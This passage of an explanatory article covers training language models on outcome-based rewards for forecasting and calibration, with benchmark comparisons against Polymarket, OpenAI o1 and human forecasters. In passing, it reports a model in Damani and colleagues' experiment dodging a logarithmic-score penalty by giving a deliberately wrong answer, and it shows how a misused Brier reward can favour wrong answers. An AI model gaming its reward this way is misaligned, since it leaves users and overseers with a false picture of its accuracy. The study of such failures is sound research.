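When 20% of results are reversed, a stated probability of 74% corresponds to a true probability of 90%. Correcting for this reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.164 to 0.051, but the correction requires knowing how often the feedback is wrong. Training for too long also reduced accuracy. When 30% of results were wrong, the model eventually memorised the errors and its accuracy fell to 73.4%, below its starting level. Stopping training when the model best predicted held-out results prevented this.

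Yuan also shows that a proper scoring rule can do harm if developers misuse it. Suppose the model gives 70% to the right answer and 20% and 10% to two wrong ones. If training uses 1 minus the Brier score as the reward for choosing an answer, the right answer gets 0.91, and the wrong ones get 0.96 and 0.99. The least likely answer gets the highest reward because the model correctly gave it the lowest probability. In one run, this reward cut accuracy on questions about the strength of a sentiment from 63.6% to 11.1%. Adjusting the probability directly to reduce the Brier score avoids the problem.

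The models in this study had at most 1.7 billion parameters, the feedback was simulated from known answers, and Yuan trained the successes-only version once in each setting. But the gap in ECE is probably too large to be due to chance.

### Training on forecasts that came true or didn't

The outcome of a forecasting question doesn't depend on what anyone thought of the forecast or, in most cases, on the forecast itself. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model read news headlines from before a given date, stated a probability, and received a penalty equal to the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for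 yes, 0 for no).

The researchers took several precautions to keep the model from using information from after the forecast date. The test questions all came after the last training question had been settled. Another model checked the headlines for later news. During training, the model saw each question only once, in order of date, because repeated passes led it to learn the answers.

The training algorithm could still undo the effect of a proper score. Standard GRPO divides the differences in reward between answers to the same question by the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model tries forecasts of 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast scores higher on average, by 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01. But with only two answers to compare, dividing by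 the standard deviation makes every difference the same size. The 100% forecast then scores higher nine times out of ten and lower once, each time by the same margin, so training favours it.

With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% were in those two tenths. Yuan cites a separate study by Bereket and Leskovec with the same finding.

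Turtel and colleagues compared their best models with OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, and with Polymarket's prices on 1,265 new questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model before this training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training with another algorithm, ReMax (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| After training with GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
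| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on outcomes improved both the score and the calibration of a fairly small model. The market still scored much better, but calibration explains little of its lead. If the gap between forecast probability and observed frequency were the same size at every probability, miscalibration would add only about 0.004 to the ReMax model's Brier score and 0.002 to the market's. Most of the 0.039 difference between their scores must therefore come from traders knowing more about which events would happen. The model's forecasts did contain some information that the prices lacked, since small simulated bets based on the forecasts made a profit of $52, compared with $39 for bets based on o1's.

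Yes-or-no questions give a weak training signal, because a model can reason badly and still be right half the time. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) therefore uses questions with open answers, such as a person's name, where a lucky guess is much less likely, and asks for both an answer and its probability. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, add that rewards based only on outcomes may train a model to state base rates or to produce reasoning that merely fits what happened.

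Using a scoring rule seems to matter more than which one is used. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several rules on 965 new questions, and every trained version had a lower Brier score and ECE than the original model. The version trained on the Brier score was best at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest ECE. A forecasting question fixes the event in advance, so the model can't avoid the logarithmic score's penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer, as a model did in an experiment by Damani and colleagues.

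Newer systems also learn to find their own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions, letting it search the web with filters to block later information. Its calibration improved by 30–40%. On 265 questions, its Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. But if the score is calculated as in the study by Turtel and colleagues, answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than either model. These questions may have been unusually hard, but the result shows that a model's calibration can improve a lot while its forecasts still give users very little information about what will happen.

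### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (*p* = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

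Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places overall. Combining more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

Other comparisons also show that the gap has almost closed. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, found that AI models probably match people with exceptional forecasting records on that benchmark. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, for the first time.

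These results show that AI systems can forecast well, but they don't show that training on outcomes is the reason. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, much of the progress comes from larger general-purpose models. Developers also add tools, data and debates between models from different companies. They test systems on old questions with the outcomes hidden, and change the instructions to see what would have worked better. This is also learning from outcomes, though the developers do some of it. If they try many sets of instructions on the same old questions, the best result will overstate how well the system will do on new ones.

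The overall scores don't show whether the bots are calibrated, since two teams can tie for different reasons. To compare their calibration, we would need to know how often events happened at each stated probability, for both teams on the same questions.

### Questions that never get an answer

If two models' forecasts differ only on questions that never resolve, the models will score the same against real outcomes. Researchers therefore have to test indirectly whether good forecasting carries over to those questions, using kinds of question that can be settled but weren't part of the training.

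Liang and colleagues' hindsight-trained chatbot was trained only on shopping, but its average accuracy on a general set of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50, whereas it was 0.43 after ordinary RLHF. Calibration seems to carry over less well to new tasks. Before the further training on bank messages, Yuan's model had an ECE of about 0.015 on the kind of task it had learned and up to 0.22 on tasks with unfamiliar categories.

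Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, describes the same doubt about the new AI forecasters, based on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute. Many of the most useful questions are conditional, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. If the city doesn't cut the budget, nobody learns the answer. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers thought the systems were still worse at these questions than the best human forecasters, but expected them to improve gradually.

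Even when a conditional question resolves, the outcome may not show what the condition caused, which is what the user wants to know. If a party wins an election and the economy then does badly, the economy may already have been weak and helped the party win. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what the change caused, then compare that with an AI system's forecast.

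Forecasting AI progress is another weak point. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such miss proves little, but forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Some experts reply that these questions are closely related, so a long run of misses may amount to one big mistake. That is a fair defence, but it also limits the evidence for the forecasters' calibration, because a hundred resolved questions that all depend on the same trend provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

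The outcomes of forecasts decades ahead will come too late to train today's models. Astral Codex Ten suggests removing all knowledge of modern events from a model and asking it to forecast them. This would provide decades of outcomes at once, as long as no trace of those events remained in the training text.
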